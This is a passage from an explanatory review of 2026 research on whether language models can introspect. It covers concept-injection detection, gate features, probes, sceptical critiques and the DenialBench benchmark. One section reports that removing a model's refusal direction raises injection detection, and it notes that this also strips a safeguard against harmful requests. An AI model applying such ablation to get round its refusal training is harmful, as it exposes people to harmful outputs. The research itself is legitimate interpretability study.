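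| The pairs with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

Preference pairs from every subject area tested produced some ability to detect injections, and no single area was necessary. The pairs did not have to concern thoughts or injections. Detection is therefore a by-product of preference training, just as accurate self-reports were a by-product of learning to choose.

The mechanism they found in a second model, Gemma 3 27B, suggests why pairs matter. Some of its features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing unusual is happening. An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, and these turn the gates down. When the researchers set the gates back to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates barely worked this way in the version that had only been through pre-training, which reported an injection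 about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Preference training may thus have helped make "No" the model's reliable answer unless something disturbs its normal activity.

Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. The model detected both injections in 23% of these pairs. This is the best answer to the objection that some injections simply push the model towards "yes", because if one direction of activity did this, pushing the opposite way should have the opposite effect.

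### A different ability after supervised training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree. In *Me, Myself, and π*, they report that introspection can arise from supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of the desired output. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. They then asked it questions that had not appeared in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model became better at predicting the words it had learned to write.

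The two results concern different abilities, so they don't conflict. A model can predict a word it has learned to write without noticing a change in its own activity. Naphade and colleagues explain the success as learned association, in which a model asked about its answer to a question gives the word it connects with that question. They also limited the model's responses to one of the 50 words used in training. A model that ignored the request for a prediction and just produced the learned word would have been right.

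Supervised training can teach a model to detect injections if the examples are about injections, although training on ordinary good answers failed to do so. Macar and colleagues trained a small addition to Gemma's network on examples of correct yes and no answers, and detection rose by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa (2026) likewise trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections.

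Naphade and colleagues also compared how well models predicted their own behaviour and that of other models. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, which suggests that they had some information the others lacked. In another test, GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing. These predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than the choices it made without reasoning did. But the researchers' explanation, based on another model, is that asking for a prediction makes a model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma. GPT-5.2 may therefore have considered the dilemma more carefully without having any access to what it would later decide.

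### The sceptics' case

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a convincing test of introspection has to show two things. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and it must come from the model's representation of those states, not just from the states themselves. A car's oil light, for example, depends on the state of the engine, but the car doesn't represent its engine as low on oil.

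Singh and colleagues first examined tests in which a model sees sentences with labels calculated from its own internal activity, and has to predict the labels of new sentences. Earlier researchers had taken success as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do about as well or better using only the individual words as they entered the network. When they broke the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always giving the most common label. The model could therefore succeed by using evidence available to anyone.

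Concept injection meets the first condition because the text stays the same. But in Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual exactly when someone had changed the model's activity. Singh and colleagues separated the two by telling some models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often reported an injected thought after such a prompt. When the researchers added a third answer option, for manipulation through the text, Llama did little better than chance at telling the two kinds of manipulation apart, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

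This shows that a model's "yes" is not a reliable report of an injection. It is weaker evidence that the model isn't monitoring itself. Someone can notice that he feels dizzy without knowing whether he stood up too fast or ate something bad. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might likewise fail to identify the source of a disturbance, and they conclude only that success in these experiments doesn't establish introspection.

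Part of the dispute is about what "introspection" should mean. Lederman and Mahowald are willing to call it introspection when a model detects an unusual internal state, even if it can't identify the state. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own states, and Lindsey admits that he has only indirect evidence that models do this. If introspection means self-knowledge caused by the state itself, as defined at the outset, these models can at least sometimes introspect about whether a state is unusual, but they have shown much less ability to introspect about what they are thinking.

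Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett (2025) point out that in many tests, an intervention could produce the right report without the model consulting the state in question, just as the bread pattern makes it write "bread". They consider detection the existing test that best guards against this, because a pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. The work on gates also begins to show how the model produces the report, and Singh and colleagues themselves describe that work as a first step towards the evidence they want. Researchers studying animals faced a similar problem with the dolphin's third paddle, and recordings of rats' neurons gave them evidence that behaviour alone could not.

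### How much a model needs to read

A correct report may also require very little self-inspection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave models nine numbered sentences, altered each model's internal activity while it read one sentence, and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify that sentence from the model's internal activity.

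Early in OLMo 3 32B's pre-training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model was still guessing. By the end, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe was right 37% of the time even before training, when the network's parameters were random. A disturbance therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model that learns to read it has not necessarily learned to inspect anything else. The model's ability was also narrow, since its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers introduced the disturbance six layers deeper.

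The disturbances were four times the size of the model's typical activity, and the researchers chose the main setting after seeing where the model did best. They also note that the probe may use different information from the model. Still, the early results show that information can be present in a network long before the network can report it.

OLMo learned to locate disturbances without any post-training, whereas Macar and colleagues found that models needed preference training to detect injections. Rubin and colleagues say their experiment doesn't test that finding, because the tasks differ. A model choosing among nine sentences only has to find the one with the strongest trace, while a model answering yes or no also has to judge how strong a trace must be to count. Pre-training may supply the information and preference training may set the threshold, though nobody has tested this directly.

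### Training that suppresses reports

Models sometimes carry signs of an injection that they don't report. Lederman and Mahowald estimated which answer the middle layers favoured in trials where their models denied an injection. The odds of "yes" in those layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but later layers reversed this. In a related experiment, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) gave a model accurate information about how introspection might work, and its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%.

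Macar and colleagues suspected that post-training was partly responsible for the low detection rate, because it teaches models to refuse some requests and often to deny having thoughts. Refusal depends largely on one direction in a network's activity. When they removed this direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which Gemma also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Four other models gave similar results. Training models to prefer answers that claimed thoughts over answers that denied them also increased true detection.

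False alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. If half of all trials contain an injection, the changed model answers 78% of them correctly, compared with 55% before. But if only 1% do, about 92% of its reports of an injection are false alarms. Removing refusals may therefore both let through more of a real signal and make the model more likely to say yes. It also removes a safeguard against harmful requests, so developers could hardly use this method in an ordinary chatbot. The small addition trained on correct answers is more promising because it produced no false alarms on new concepts.

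In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) makes the much broader claim that developers train models to deny having experiences or preferences, and that this makes all their reports about themselves less trustworthy. The evidence is DenialBench, a benchmark of 4,595 conversations from 115 models. Each model was asked what writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, responded to that prompt, and then described and rated its "thinking" in a questionnaire. Other language models labelled the answers as denials, hedges or neither, and people checked a sample.

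Models denied having preferences in 11% of conversations and, in the questionnaire, denied having experiences in 18%. Of the 115 models, 84 denied each in no more than a quarter of conversations. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models denied both in 82% to 95% of conversations, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations but denied having experiences in 85%.

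DenialBench measures how often models deny having experiences, but it doesn't show whether training taught them to, because DeTure never compares a model before and after any stage of training. The similarity between models from the same company is consistent with a deliberate policy, but shared data and methods could also explain it. The questionnaire's introduction cites research on introspection, which could lead some models to claim experiences and others to object.

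There is also no way to tell which answers are true. DeTure treats a model's choice of a writing prompt as evidence that it has preferences, and so concludes that a denial must be false. But a model will choose a prompt because someone asked it to, and it may not be denying that it has preferences in that thin sense. DeTure also notes that models which denied having preferences still proposed stories about thresholds, archives and erased memories, and interprets this as suppressed talk about consciousness. Human writing about AI is full of these themes, so mimicry explains the stories at least as well.

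DeTure's most serious concern is that training models to give false reports about themselves would make them less honest elsewhere. DenialBench doesn't test this, but DeTure proposes comparing denial rates with how accurately models' written reasoning explains their answers. A more direct test would be to train copies of one model to deny experiences, claim them or express uncertainty, and then measure how accurately each copy reported preferences learned through Atkinson's method. The copy trained to claim experiences would probably do best on DenialBench, which gives higher scores for fewer denials, even if it knew no more about itself than the others.
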